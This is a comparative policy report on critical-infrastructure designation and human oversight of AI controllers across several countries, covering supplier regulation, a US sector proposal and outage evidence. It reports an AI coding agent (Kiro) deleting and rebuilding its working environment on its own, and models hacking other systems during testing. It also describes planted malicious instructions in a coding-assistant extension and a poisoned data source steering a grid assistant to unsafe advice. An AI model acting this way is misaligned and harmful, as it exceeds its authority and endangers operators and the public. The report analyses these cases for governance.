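British officials use "critical national infrastructure" as a policy term, not a legal one. It covers 13 long-standing sectors, including energy, water, health and food, and government departments decide which assets within them matter most. The government publishes the names of the sectors but not the assets. In September 2024 it added data centres, the first addition since space and defence in 2015. It promised them a dedicated team of officials and priority help from the security agencies, but gave their owners no new duties for AI or anything else.

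The legal duties come from a separate instrument, *The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018*, which sets thresholds for each essential service. In Great Britain, an electricity distributor is covered if it could disrupt supply to more than 250,000 final customers. CMS's *UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* gives the same figure for companies that supply electricity, and 2 gigawatts for those that generate it. In Northern Ireland, any licensed distributor is covered, however many customers it serves.

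An operator above the threshold must manage the risks to its computer systems, take steps to keep the service going, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Regulators can also designate a smaller operator if an incident there would probably cause significant disruption. These duties aren't specific to AI, and none requires an override.

The high threshold does less harm in Great Britain than it would elsewhere, because 14 large regional networks, all far above it, deliver most of the electricity. The small distributors mostly run the wires in new housing developments scattered around the country. Germany has more than 800 distributors, many of them owned by towns, and the same threshold there would exclude whole cities.

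The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, brings the two lists closer together. As introduced, it puts duties on data centres above a certain size and on companies that manage other firms' IT, lets regulators designate critical suppliers, and speeds up incident reporting. It does not require human oversight of AI, so an AI controller at a covered company still counts as one more computer system to secure.

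Britain relies on its sector regulators to govern AI itself. *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), guidance from the energy regulator Ofgem, covers governance, risk and staff competence, and the May 2026 version added a practice on explaining how organisations use AI. Ofgem describes the guidance as good practice and encourages the sector to adopt it. Unlike the cyber regulations, it applies to energy companies of every size, but a distributor that ignores it does not break any rule.

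Under this arrangement, vendors aren't left uncertain about their AI duties because they have hardly any. The public is more likely to be mistaken. People who hear that the government has declared a sector critical might assume that a person must be able to stop the AI there, but neither British list requires that.

### China: regulators choose, and don't publish

China's rules on critical information infrastructure, in force since September 2021, list sectors such as energy, transport, water, finance and public communications. The regulator for each sector writes its own criteria. It must consider how important a computer system is to the sector's core business, how much damage its failure or a data leak could do, and how this would affect other sectors. The regulator applies the criteria, tells the operators concerned, and reports the results to the Ministry of Public Security, but there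 is no public list.

Chinese regulators identify critical systems and networks, whereas EU governments under the CER Directive identify entities. A large power company in China can therefore have its dispatch system listed but not its billing system. This approach suits an AI rule better because it identifies the equipment that could do the damage.

The operator of an identified system needs a dedicated security team, emergency plans with regular drills, and a security test at least once a year. It must favour secure and trustworthy products, and any purchase that could affect national security must pass a government review. The maker of an AI controller may first learn from that review that its customer operates an identified system.

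China's AI rules mostly apply to services for the public rather than to critical infrastructure. Those issued between 2022 and 2025 cover recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content. The generative AI measures of 2023 exempt companies that use the technology without offering it to the public, so the provider of a consumer chatbot has more AI-specific duties than a grid operator that uses AI to switch power lines. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 mention AI, but they commit the state to monitoring its risks and don't require operators to supervise it.

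In China, a voluntary document links critical infrastructure to human oversight of AI, which the binding rules do not. In September 2024, a national standards committee on cybersecurity published an AI safety framework with advice for users in key areas, including critical information infrastructure. Under the framework, these users should keep AI under human control, avoid relying entirely on its decisions, and be able to switch quickly to manual or traditional systems after an accident. The advice on fallback goes further than Korea's notice or the EU's Article 14. Companies can ignore the framework without penalty, although Chinese regulators sometimes turn such documents into standards later.

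Under this design, a regulator that understands its sector can include a small but vital system that a numerical threshold would miss. It can also leave such a system out, and because of the secrecy, no customer or researcher would know.

### One controller, five answers

Suppose an electricity distributor with 80,000 customers buys an AI controller for its power lines. When a tree brings down a line, the software opens switches on either side of the damage, then closes others so that electricity reaches the remaining customers by another route. Engineers call this fault location, isolation and service restoration. It can shorten power cuts, but in the worst case the software sends current into a line that a repair crew is touching.

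| Regime | Is it inside the boundary? | Human oversight of the AI | Other duties on the distributor | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Only if the government has named the distributor | If named, yes, from December 2027 | Probably NIS2 continuity measures | A ministry's decision |
| South Korea | Probably, as high-impact AI | Yes for the vendor, unclear for the distributor | Unclear under the AI law | The use and its risk |
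| Australia | No, unless the minister declares the network critical | None | None under the SOCI Act | Number of customers |
| United Kingdom | No in Great Britain unless a regulator designates it, yes in Northern Ireland | None, only guidance | Cybersecurity and incident reporting if covered | Number of customers, or the licence |
| China | Only if the regulator has identified the control system | None, only voluntary advice | If identified, drills and yearly tests | Importance of the system |

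These are only the AI and infrastructure rules. All five places also have general electricity safety law, which would usually apply to a switching accident whatever caused it. For example, British distributors of any size must prevent danger and interruptions as far as reasonably practicable.

The controller may or may not be covered under the EU rules. It should qualify as a safety component because it protects people from touching a live wire by isolating a fallen line. As with the pump controllers, whether it is covered then depends on the ministry's threshold. Germany has traditionally used a threshold of 500,000 people served, and 80,000 customers, perhaps 170,000 people, would fall well short.

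Korea's classification of the product is more certain because neither the ministry nor the vendor has to know how many customers the distributor has. The vendor can classify the controller before the first sale, and the classification is the same for every buyer. That solves the problem the Commission has with secret lists. But the supplier has the duty, while the person who needs to press the stop button works for the distributor.

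Australia and Great Britain both decide whether the distributor is covered by counting its customers, and they differ only in the threshold. If the distributor merged with a neighbour and had 120,000 customers, it would need a risk management programme in Australia but would still have no cyber duties in Great Britain. At 260,000 customers, it would be covered in both. Even then, neither country would require anyone to be able to overrule the controller, so for this system the lack of an AI duty matters more than the threshold.

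In China, the result depends on how the network is organised. Two state-owned companies distribute most of the country's electricity, so a network with 80,000 customers would usually be a county branch of one of them. If the branch's switches are operated through a regional control system that the regulator has identified as critical infrastructure, the controller could come under the security rules as part of that system, but it might not if the branch runs its own small system.

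Changing the software instead of the company gives a different pattern. Suppose the vendor removes the automatic switching, so that the program only recommends which switches to open and an engineer opens them. The Australian, British and Chinese answers stay the same. In the EU, the tool might no longer be high-risk because it only gives advice. In Korea, it would still influence the supply of energy, and the vendor would have to decide whether leaving the switching to an engineer reduces the risk enough to take the tool out of the high-impact class.

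## Shared suppliers and the proposal to designate AI itself

Most of these regimes base designation on the importance of each network operator. Suppose 40 electricity distributors, each with 80,000 customers, buy the same AI controller. Together they supply 3.2 million customers, but none of them reaches the Australian or British threshold, and EU governments might not designate any of them. If the vendor sends out a faulty update, all 40 networks may have the fault by morning, and the distributors can't easily lend each other repair crews.

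The vendor has suppliers too. Its controller might send data to a large AI model that another company developed, and that model might run in a third company's data centres. Large operators also depend on outside suppliers. Ten designated utilities could each have a sensible fallback plan, but if all ten plans rely on the same cloud company, one outage there could make them all fail at once.

Organisations that use the same model can all make the same mistake at once. ARI, the advocacy group that wants the United States to designate AI, calls this "algorithmic monoculture", a phrase it borrows from the standards institute NIST. ARI's best example involves the coding assistant Amazon Q Developer. In July 2025 an attacker added malicious instructions to the assistant's official extension, which had 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error stopped the instructions from running. ARI doesn't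 say how many of the extension's users worked for infrastructure operators, so the case mainly shows how far one supplier's lapse can spread.

A run of outages in November 2026 hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and major banks. According to Gooding (2026), in *Trump's pick for internet security chief questioned over "cyber 9/11" fears*, officials insisted that nobody had coordinated the outages. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, notes that hurried patches for security flaws that AI had found reportedly caused them. If so, AI contributed to the failures without controlling anything, and a duty to supervise AI controllers would not have helped.

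Some lists do include suppliers. The CER Directive's list includes cloud and data centre companies, so an EU government can designate them, but the list has no entry for companies that develop AI models. The EU's AI Act instead requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This requirement does not cover systems outside the high-risk class, and a small vendor of pump software has little bargaining power over a company that sells AI models worldwide.

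### How financial regulators reach the supplier

Banks moved much of their computing to a few cloud companies, so financial regulators had to deal with shared suppliers early. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets designate a technology supplier as critical. They consider how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are, how much they rely on it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. Indirect reliance also counts, so if a hundred banks use the same AI model through different software vendors, that adds to the developer's importance.

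One of the three authorities then becomes the supplier's lead overseer. The overseer can demand documents, inspect premises and issue recommendations. A supplier that withholds documents or blocks an inspection can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The supplier can decline a recommendation if it explains why. As a last resort, national regulators can make banks stop using the supplier.

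The authorities published their first list on 18 November 2025. It had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as IBM, Oracle, SAP, Bloomberg, Deutsche Telekom and Tata Consultancy Services. None was a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The list drew on contracts that financial firms reported in spring 2025, when probably few of them depended directly on an AI developer for anything critical. But the big cloud companies sell access to AI models, so the list already covers some of the ways AI reaches banks. DORA's definition of a technology service is broad enough to include an AI model that a bank uses over the internet, and the authorities have to update the list every year.

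Britain's regime for "critical third parties" is stricter on paper. Under a 2023 law, the Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The regulators' rules, in force since January 2025, require the supplier itself to map what its services depend on, test how it would cope with severe disruption, and report incidents. Regulators can also give it orders and restrict its sales to financial firms.

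The Treasury has been slow to use this power. In October 2025 a fault in Amazon's cloud region in Virginia disrupted Lloyds Bank and the British tax authority's website, and the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked why the Treasury hadn't designated Amazon. In January 2026 the committee complained that the Treasury still hadn't designated any company. It urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers, and urged regulators to run AI-specific stress tests.

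DORA and the British rules deal almost entirely with keeping services available and secure. Suppose a bank uses an outside AI model to hold payments that look fraudulent. The rules are designed for cases where the model goes offline. If it stays online but wrongly holds every payment from one town, the supplier has kept its service running and the bank has to sort out the problem. DORA mentions the quality of services, which an ambitious overseer might use to ask about a model's errors, but neither regime requires the supplier to make its AI easy to overrule.

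Only one designation power here concerns how a model behaves. Under a different part of the AI Act, the European Commission can classify a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities to qualify if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can also consider how many businesses use it. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and attack. These duties apply whether or not any government has designated the developer's customers as critical infrastructure, but they don't give a utility's staff a way to stop software built on the model.

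### The case for a seventeenth sector

The United States has no equivalent of DORA that covers infrastructure in general. ARI's answer, in its August 2026 paper, is to add AI to the list of critical sectors. It defines the AI sector as the organisations, facilities and technologies whose primary purpose is to develop, train, deploy and operate AI, and divides it into four parts:

- **Brains:** model design and training, the systems for testing models, and model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned.
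- **Brawn:** data centres and the hardware in them that runs AI.
- **Building blocks:** chip design, chip factories and their supply chain.
- **Benefit delivery:** the platforms that serve AI to customers.

Infrastructure from other sectors would become part of the AI sector if a company built it for AI computing. A power plant on a data centre campus would count, but the regional grid would stay in the energy sector.

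ARI applies CISA's four criteria for a new sector: coherence, severity, a governance gap and benefit from coordination. It bases its case for coherence on the shared purpose in the definition. That seems no weaker than the basis for the commercial facilities sector, though the daily work of running a chip factory has little in common with that of running a chatbot.

ARI's case for severity relies heavily on how widely people use AI, citing a 2024 survey in which 64% of US federal employees and 51% of state and local ones used AI applications several times a week or more. Frequent use doesn't necessarily mean dependence, because an office that loses its AI assistant for a day can usually keep working. The paper's evidence about concentration is stronger, since a compromised model could damage many customers before any of them noticed. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck three Amazon data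 centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) describes as the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI.

ARI compares AI with space and the bioeconomy, which President Biden left off the list of critical infrastructure sectors in 2024. It quotes officials who said that a separate space sector made no sense because space was already part of "many different sectors", and that risks to the bioeconomy weren't unique enough. ARI argues that AI has a governance gap because it has no regulator comparable to the agencies that oversee satellites. It adds that AI faces unusual threats, such as attackers who corrupt training data, steal weights or copy a model by querying it repeatedly.

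This answers the bioeconomy objection better than the space objection. AI is spread across other sectors at least as widely as satellites are, and ARI's argument depends on that. Theft and copying are also mainly threats to the developer and the country's technological lead. A stolen model still works for its owner, so the theft by itself wouldn't interrupt a service such as water supply.

The case for designating AI is strongest on the criterion of coordination. ARI argues that AI companies have good commercial reasons to protect themselves, but that this protection "stops at the firm's perimeter". No developer has much reason to work out what happens to hospitals if a substation near a cluster of data centres fails.

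ARI asks the president to designate the sector in a national security memorandum. The memorandum would:

- give AI a lead agency, which would work with other agencies and companies on security standards
- identify the most important AI companies as Systemically Important Entities
- have the intelligence agencies assess threats to the sector and share what they can
- bring AI companies under the 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks
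- let the lead agency coordinate powers such as the Defense Production Act to secure supplies and speed up construction

It also recommends that CISA and NIST sort AI systems by capability, use, sector and potential harm, to help decide which companies belong in the proposed AI sector. It recommends that Congress have CISA set up a task force to audit the physical, digital and personnel security of AI data centres and develop enforceable standards with the industry. Congress would also fund security research through DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

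In June 2026 the American Security Project, a think tank, proposed a narrower version that would make only AI data centres the seventeenth sector. It points out that data centres now fall under several sectors with different lead agencies, and that no general federal rule requires background checks for people who work there. A House subcommittee held a hearing on the idea in spring 2026. ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Andy Ogles, a Republican member of the subcommittee, said the current framework doesn't make clear which agency is responsible for understanding the risk.

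### Overlap, and who would be in charge

Many of the companies ARI has in mind already fit the information technology sector. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told CyberScoop (*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*) that he expects the government to cover the most advanced models eventually, through either a new sector or an existing one. He also said ANCHOR-CI, the new system for confidential talks with industry, lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. If that is right, CISA could add a large AI developer without waiting for the president.

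Existing sectors already overlap, so it is unclear what a separate AI sector would add. CISA was developing plans for an AI information-sharing centre in February 2026 without such a sector, and its acting director said in July that the agency was moving away from broad sectors towards specific assets and systems, according to GovCIO Media. Adding AI as a seventeenth sector would go against that shift.

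Designating AI might not trigger the reporting duty either. Congress tied the 2022 law to the 2013 list of sectors, so a court could decide that a new memorandum can't add AI to that list. Large AI developers might have to report anyway, because CISA's proposed rule would cover big companies in the information technology sector. In that case, designation would change little for them.

Choosing a lead agency could be harder than choosing the sector. The ARI paper asks for an agency specific to AI, but one of its writers, Jessica Maksimov, told CyberScoop that CISA makes the most sense because it already leads eight sectors and works across departments. Hayden predicted that agencies would fight over the role, and noted that the Commerce and Treasury departments have had more influence over AI policy under President Trump. He compared it to the attempt to choose a lead agency for space, where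 every agency had to agree on who came first.

CISA is also poorly placed to win that fight. It lost about a third of its workforce after the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Its acting director later told staff that it planned to hire more than 300 people. Bob Kolasky, a former head of CISA's risk management centre, thinks the agency is well placed to lead on AI and that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic will eventually be designated. But he warned against telling a new sector to work like the other 16, because those are "all over the place".

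### The administration's position since September 2026

The White House has addressed AI security but has not taken up the designation proposal. On 29 September, ahead of a White House summit on rules for AI, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said the government wanted to weave AI into critical infrastructure to defend it against hackers. He also urged chief executives to monitor the AI agents they use there, according to Starks (2026), in *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*. His call for monitoring comes closer to human oversight than anything in the designation proposal, but it is only advice.

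The administration then gave AI security work to a White House task force that excluded CISA. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported on 2 November that experts thought the exclusion could make it harder for the task force to work with infrastructure operators. The exclusion weakens the case for ARI's preferred lead agency more than the case for designation itself. The administration doesn't seem to have publicly accepted or rejected a new sector, and supporters were still lobbying for one in late November.

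### The charge that designation would be used against critics

The most hostile account of the proposal came from Daniel Boguslaw of The American Prospect, a progressive magazine. He argued on 20 November 2026 that designation would let AI companies and federal law enforcement exchange more information about US citizens. His sources said it would mainly increase surveillance of individual critics of AI. In an earlier article, he described how Anthropic tracks protests near its executives and offices, reports threats to the police and follows "persons of interest" over time. Anthropic didn't respond to his request for comment. Boguslaw feared that designated companies could shape how federal agencies see their opponents, and that people who campaign against data centres might be labelled extremists as a result.

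Boguslaw loosely describes ARI as a booster of the industry, but the group usually campaigns for tighter AI rules. Whatever ARI's motive, the confidential talks that come with designation can cover physical threats. Federal law also exempts much of what companies voluntarily tell DHS about infrastructure security from public records requests, so someone whose name came up might never find out.

There are two reasons to doubt that designation would be decisive. First, federal monitoring of AI's critics appears to have begun without it. Attack of the Fanboy's *Over 1,000 leaked government pages*, a second-hand account of reporting by WIRED, describes FBI and DHS documents on people critical of AI. Private firms also sell intelligence on these critics. The American Prospect's *Private Intelligence Firms Selling Dossiers on AI Data Center Critics* (2026) reports on one that offers companies briefings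 on hostility to the technology sector. Second, some of the threats are real. The American Security Project reports that people have thrown homemade explosives at equipment outside data centres, and an agency that ignored this would be failing at its job.

Still, what happened to the 2017 election designation is a reason not to rely on promises about how officials will use a label. A more concrete risk for protesters may come from state trespass laws such as Montana's and Ohio's. Federal designation wouldn't change which sites those laws cover, but it would give legislators a reason to add data centres. A memorandum could reduce the danger by barring agencies from sharing information about lawful protest and requiring them to publish, in aggregate, what they do share. ARI's recommendations don't include such limits.

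### Protecting AI or supervising it

People who argue about designation often confuse protecting AI systems from thieves, hackers and drones with making the companies that own and use AI supervise what it does. A well-guarded model can still give bad advice, and supervising it closely won't keep it online if somebody cuts a cable.

The ARI paper cites a review of 74 studies in health care, aviation and the military as evidence that human oversight gets worse once an automated system offers an answer. This is a serious problem for an engineer deciding whether to trust a recommendation about a valve. But ARI's recommendations concern lead agencies, threat reports, security standards and supply chains. None of them would require anyone to train that engineer, give her an override or keep a fallback ready.

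| Tool | Can it reach an AI developer? | Protection from failure and attack | Supervision of what the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Yes, but none was on the first list | Inspections and recommendations | Hardly any |
| UK critical third parties | Yes, but the list was empty in January 2026 | Binding rules on resilience | Hardly any |
| EU rules on systemic-risk models | Yes | Cybersecurity for the model | Testing and risk reduction by the developer, with no override for the utility |
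| Proposed US sector | Yes | Help, coordination and voluntary standards | None |

Under current American law, designation would achieve part of the first aim and none of the second. AI companies would get a lead agency, priority for federal help, confidential councils and threat intelligence. CyberScoop also lists free incident response and cybersecurity software, which might help a small data centre operator but would hardly matter to Google. The American Security Project describes lead agencies as having authority to set minimum security requirements, but the role itself doesn't give them that authority. ARI implicitly concedes this when it asks Congress for enforceable standards.

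Even a reporting duty would mostly serve the first aim, because the 2022 law concerns attacks on a company's own systems. In 2026 some advanced models hacked other systems during testing. A developer whose model broke into someone else's network wouldn't clearly have to report it under that law, since nobody had attacked the developer. Johnson's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that House Democrats had responded to the hacks by signalling that they would investigate AI companies and seek new rules. Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing the laws it already had. Senator Mark Warner had proposed a package of legislation in July, which King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) summarises as new rules for frontier models and data centres. Any duty to supervise AI would have to come from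 a law of this kind.

Designating AI as the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector could affect oversight indirectly if another rule used the sector list to set its scope, as California's SB 833 would have done with the existing 16. Such rules apply to AI that helps operate infrastructure, so they would cover the software that controls cooling and fire alarms in a data centre. They would not cover the model running on its servers, because the model is what the data centre produces. A pump controller that depended on that model would be no more closely supervised than before.

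## What is known about the size of the gaps and the harm they do

Nobody has counted the AI systems that could disrupt an essential service but that no oversight rule covers. A count would need an inventory of the AI that operators run, and neither the EU nor the United States has one. The evidence is indirect and comes from studies that sort AI products into the AI Act's legal classes, interviews with operators, and several large failures of ordinary software, which show how disruption spreads.

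### Sorting AI products into legal classes

The best-known count predates the AI Act. In March 2023 the appliedAI Initiative, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, published *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*. Its staff took 106 AI systems from a public library of examples covering ten business functions, such as accounting, marketing, logistics and production. They checked whether each system met the drafts' definition of AI, whether the law would apply to it, and whether the law would ban it or, if not, classify it as high-risk.

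The initiative classed 19 systems (18%) as high-risk and 44 (42%) as low-risk, and thought one might be banned. It could not classify the other 42 (40%), so the high-risk share could have been from 18% to 58%. The European Commission had estimated 5% to 15% in 2021. After talking to EU institutions, the initiative expected most of the unclear systems not to be high-risk.

In five of the unclear cases, the doubt was about critical infrastructure. One was software that finds security weaknesses in a company's computers. It had a single purpose, but whether it was high-risk depended on whether the customer ran critical infrastructure. The initiative couldn't tell whether the seller was allowed to settle the classification by restricting who could use the software. Another system predicted road hazards for a gas company's delivery trucks to prevent accidents, but it was unclear whether a tool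 for one company's trucks helped to manage road traffic.

The initiative also had to choose between a national and a European definition of critical infrastructure. It used the German one, which set a threshold of 500,000 users for an intelligent transport system, but doubted that such thresholds suited software that a vendor can copy to any number of customers. The final Act settled some of these questions by adopting the EU definition and excluding tools used only for cybersecurity. The initiative had also asked whether having a backup takes an AI system out of the high-risk class, and the Commission's 2026 draft only partly resolves that question.

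The study is a poor guide to infrastructure because it deliberately covered general business functions and left out most industry-specific uses. But one of its unclear cases resembles the night-time pump optimiser. Linde, which makes industrial gases, used AI to adjust compressors, pumps and turbines in a plant to reduce its energy use. The initiative couldn't classify the system because it didn't know whether the plant's energy supply counted as safety-critical.

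By September 2024 the collection had grown to 641 systems, held in the *Risk Classification Database* (2024) of the appliedAI Institute, a sister organisation. The institute warns that the classifications date from 2023, do not account for the Article 6(3) filter, and lean towards industry, Germany and the EU.

A larger and newer count, the appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, covers 628 German AI startups and 2,451 uses of their products. A language model classified each use from the startups' public descriptions, lawyers reviewed the results, and the institute recorded the riskiest use for each startup. The institute couldn't classify 69 startups, and 142 of the remaining 559 (25.4%) had at least one high-risk product.

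That share is of little use for judging infrastructure, because the institute didn't break it down by Annex III area. Of the 369 startups it assigned to an industry, two worked in water, sewerage and waste, eight in the supply of electricity, gas and steam, and nine in energy. A survey of startups also leaves out the large, long-established engineering companies that sell utilities much of their control software.

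The institute also finished its work before the Commission published its draft guidelines in May 2026. The institute suggested that predictive maintenance for wind turbines might be high-risk, but the Commission later excluded its own examples of predictive maintenance from that category. Under the Commission's reading, the infrastructure part of the 25.4% is probably too high.

Neither count measures the gap. The low-risk products include marketing tools that could not interrupt a service, and a product classed as high-risk may still fall outside the rules if the utility using it has not been designated as critical infrastructure.

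Operator counts give a rough idea of how many could fall outside the rules. Germany has more than 5,000 water suppliers, and only a small fraction serve at least 500,000 people, the traditional German threshold. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, but fewer than a tenth of them serve about four-fifths of the people supplied. A rule limited to the largest operators would therefore miss nearly all operators but a much smaller share of customers. These figures don't show how many small operators use AI.

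### Analysis or control

An AI system that forecasts demand can mislead an engineer, but one that operates the pumps can do damage before the engineer notices. There is little evidence on how many operators have moved from using AI for forecasts to letting it run the pumps.

*Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) draws on federal reports about AI in finance, energy and water, which CSET, a Georgetown research centre, reviewed to prepare for a June 2024 workshop. It found that companies had long used AI to detect anomalies and cyberattacks. Their use of AI in operational technology, the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes, was fairly limited, partly because operators feared causing errors there. The review found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology. For water, it found no current or near-term use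 of any AI in operational technology, though the Environmental Protection Agency's documents were dated.

Crichton and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew how many of the thousands of companies in the three sectors used AI, or for what. They also noted that some federal reports discussed AI that helps control energy infrastructure without specifying what kind of AI they meant, and that many uses in the technical literature had never been used outside the laboratory.

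*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research, concludes that infrastructure operators are adopting generative AI and AI agents faster than the methods for checking them are maturing. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, Lee (2026) argues that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they can monitor its effects on their equipment. Lee runs Dragos, which sells that kind of monitoring, so he has a commercial interest in the claim. No public survey seems to show how many utilities let AI operate equipment and how many only take its advice.

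Some operators do hand over control to AI. In 2018 Google described an AI system, built with its subsidiary DeepMind, that directly adjusted the cooling in several of its data centres every five minutes. A local control system checked each instruction against safety limits, and staff could take back control at any time, returning the cooling to conventional rules. No law required Google to provide this override or fallback. The system's purpose was to save energy, so on the Commission's draft reading it would probably not be a safety component, even in a European data centre whose operator a government had designated as critical.

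### Has AI ever cut off an essential service?

There seems to be no publicly documented case in which an AI system running infrastructure cut off an essential service. The closest cases are smaller or less direct.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro had contributed to a 13-hour service interruption the previous December. Engineers had let the tool make changes on its own, and it deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed an employee's overly broad access permissions, not the AI, and pointed out that the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one part of China. No essential service stopped, but oversight rules aim to prevent this kind of failure, in which an AI agent has too much authority and no second person approves its actions.

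In San Francisco that same month, a power cut left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's driverless cars are designed to treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. So many cars asked at once that a backlog formed, and cars stopped in the road, adding to the congestion. The power cut caused the problem, not the AI, but there were too few remote staff to handle so many requests at the same time.

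Thapa and colleagues illustrate their argument with a grid operator whose AI assistant draws on manuals and incident records. An attacker tampers with one of these sources, the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and a tired operator under time pressure accepts it. Nobody has reported such an event. The scenario is useful mainly because it involves an advisory tool, a type of system that the Commission's draft mostly leaves out.

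The lack of cases is some evidence that the harm so far is small, because a long blackout is hard to hide and investigators would look for its cause. The lack of cases is weaker evidence about near misses and short local failures, because few operators have to report what part AI played. Crichton and colleagues found that companies lacked a clear idea of what counts as an AI incident. If control by AI is only now becoming common, the lack of cases is an even weaker guide to future harm.

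### Three outages that had nothing to do with AI oversight

Advocates of wider designation often cite three recent supplier failures. These can show what happens when many organisations depend on a company that is left off the critical infrastructure lists or barely regulated. None was a failure to supervise AI, and they don't show that unsupervised AI is dangerous.

In February 2024, criminals used stolen credentials to break into Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that processed about 15 billion American medical transactions a year. They entered through a remote access portal that had no multi-factor authentication and encrypted the company's systems, so pharmacies couldn't check insurance and hospitals couldn't bill. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 74% reported a direct effect on patient care, such as delays in authorising treatment. UnitedHealth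 paid a $22 million ransom, and the attack exposed the data of about 190 million people.

Health care is one of the 16 critical sectors. It isn't public whether the company was also on the secret list of top operators, but being listed would have brought it no security duties and probably wouldn't have stopped the attack. Federal health privacy law applied to the company but didn't explicitly require multi-factor authentication. A specific rule might have stopped the attack, but the health department proposed one only afterwards.

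In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that made Windows computers crash as they started. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had failed, by Microsoft's estimate, and many needed someone to delete a file by hand. The crashes affected airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres. CrowdStrike's products use machine learning, but the fault was in an ordinary configuration file, which supplied 21 values to software that expected 20.

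CrowdStrike's customers belonged to listed sectors, but the company faced little regulation of how it released updates. Executive Order 13636 kept commercial products like its software off the American list of top operators. CrowdStrike is also not on the EU financial regulators' first list of suppliers. An overseer with real powers could have asked why the update went to everyone at once. After the crash, the company began releasing such updates in stages.

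The airlines' experience is a better argument for fallback plans than for lists of critical infrastructure. American Airlines and Delta are both in the transportation sector and received the same faulty file. American had largely recovered by the end of the first day, while Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days because its crew-assignment system couldn't catch up.

The October 2025 fault that disrupted Lloyds Bank and the British tax authority began in Amazon's cloud data centres in Virginia. Two copies of an automated program that maintains the internet address of a large database service interfered with each other, and one deleted the address. The program couldn't repair the damage, so engineers restored the address by hand. Knock-on failures lasted about 15 hours and affected thousands of companies. Amazon then switched off the program worldwide until it could fix the fault.

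Neither the EU nor Britain had designated Amazon's cloud business when the fault surfaced. Earlier designation probably wouldn't have prevented the fault, which lay dormant until an unusual delay exposed it. But designation might have led regulators to ask banks how they would cope without the affected region.

This outage comes closest to the problem of AI oversight, although the program followed fixed rules. The automation made an error it could not correct, and people had to diagnose it while other systems were failing. Amazon's engineers knew the system well and had the authority to turn it off. A small utility that buys an AI controller from a vendor would have neither that knowledge nor that authority unless someone had planned for it.

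The analogy has limits. All three companies served thousands of customers, so their failures support rules for shared suppliers more than rules for a single waterworks. In each case a system stopped working, so these failures are a poor guide to AI that keeps running and makes bad decisions. The damage was also visible within hours, but damage from a controller that slowly wears out a pump may not be.

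### Small operators

Designation can also leave gaps among operators that do belong to a listed sector. Participants in the June 2024 workshop, who came from government, research, industry and five critical sectors, thought that an operator's money and staff strongly affect both whether it can adopt AI and whether it can manage the risks. They suggested giving poorer operators funding, training data and skilled staff, and extending the mutual help that utilities already give one another in emergencies.

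Large companies had trouble too. One participant described AI risk as a "hot potato" that executives passed to one another. Many organisations were unsure how to use NIST's AI risk framework together with its cybersecurity framework.

These are the impressions of invited participants at an event that Microsoft funded, and Crichton and colleagues did not measure how far small operators lag behind. The effect on the coverage gap is also unclear. Few uncovered systems exist if small operators can't afford AI, but if vendors build it into standard equipment, small operators will get it anyway and be the least able to supervise it.

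Enforcement figures from the water sector support the worry about capacity, because organisations that would have to supervise AI often fail to meet their existing duties. In May 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency reported that more than 70% of the water systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating basic requirements of the federal law on risk assessments and emergency plans. Some had left default passwords unchanged.

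A small operator can still have a good fallback. The municipal water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, was not important enough for any national list of top operators. In November 2023 hackers linked to Iran took over a device that regulated its water pressure. Staff switched to manual operation, and customers kept their water. The staff's knowledge of how to run the pumps helped, but an AI controller could gradually make that knowledge unnecessary in daily work.

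### AI tools that nobody approved

Oversight rules depend on operators knowing which AI they use. In the Australian interviews already described, only one operator reported no unapproved AI use, and it had blocked such tools early and comprehensively. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found that some staff kept using unapproved tools even when they had an approved alternative, and that remote work made this harder to detect because staff could use their own devices. One interviewee admitted using an unapproved tool to prepare a technical report.

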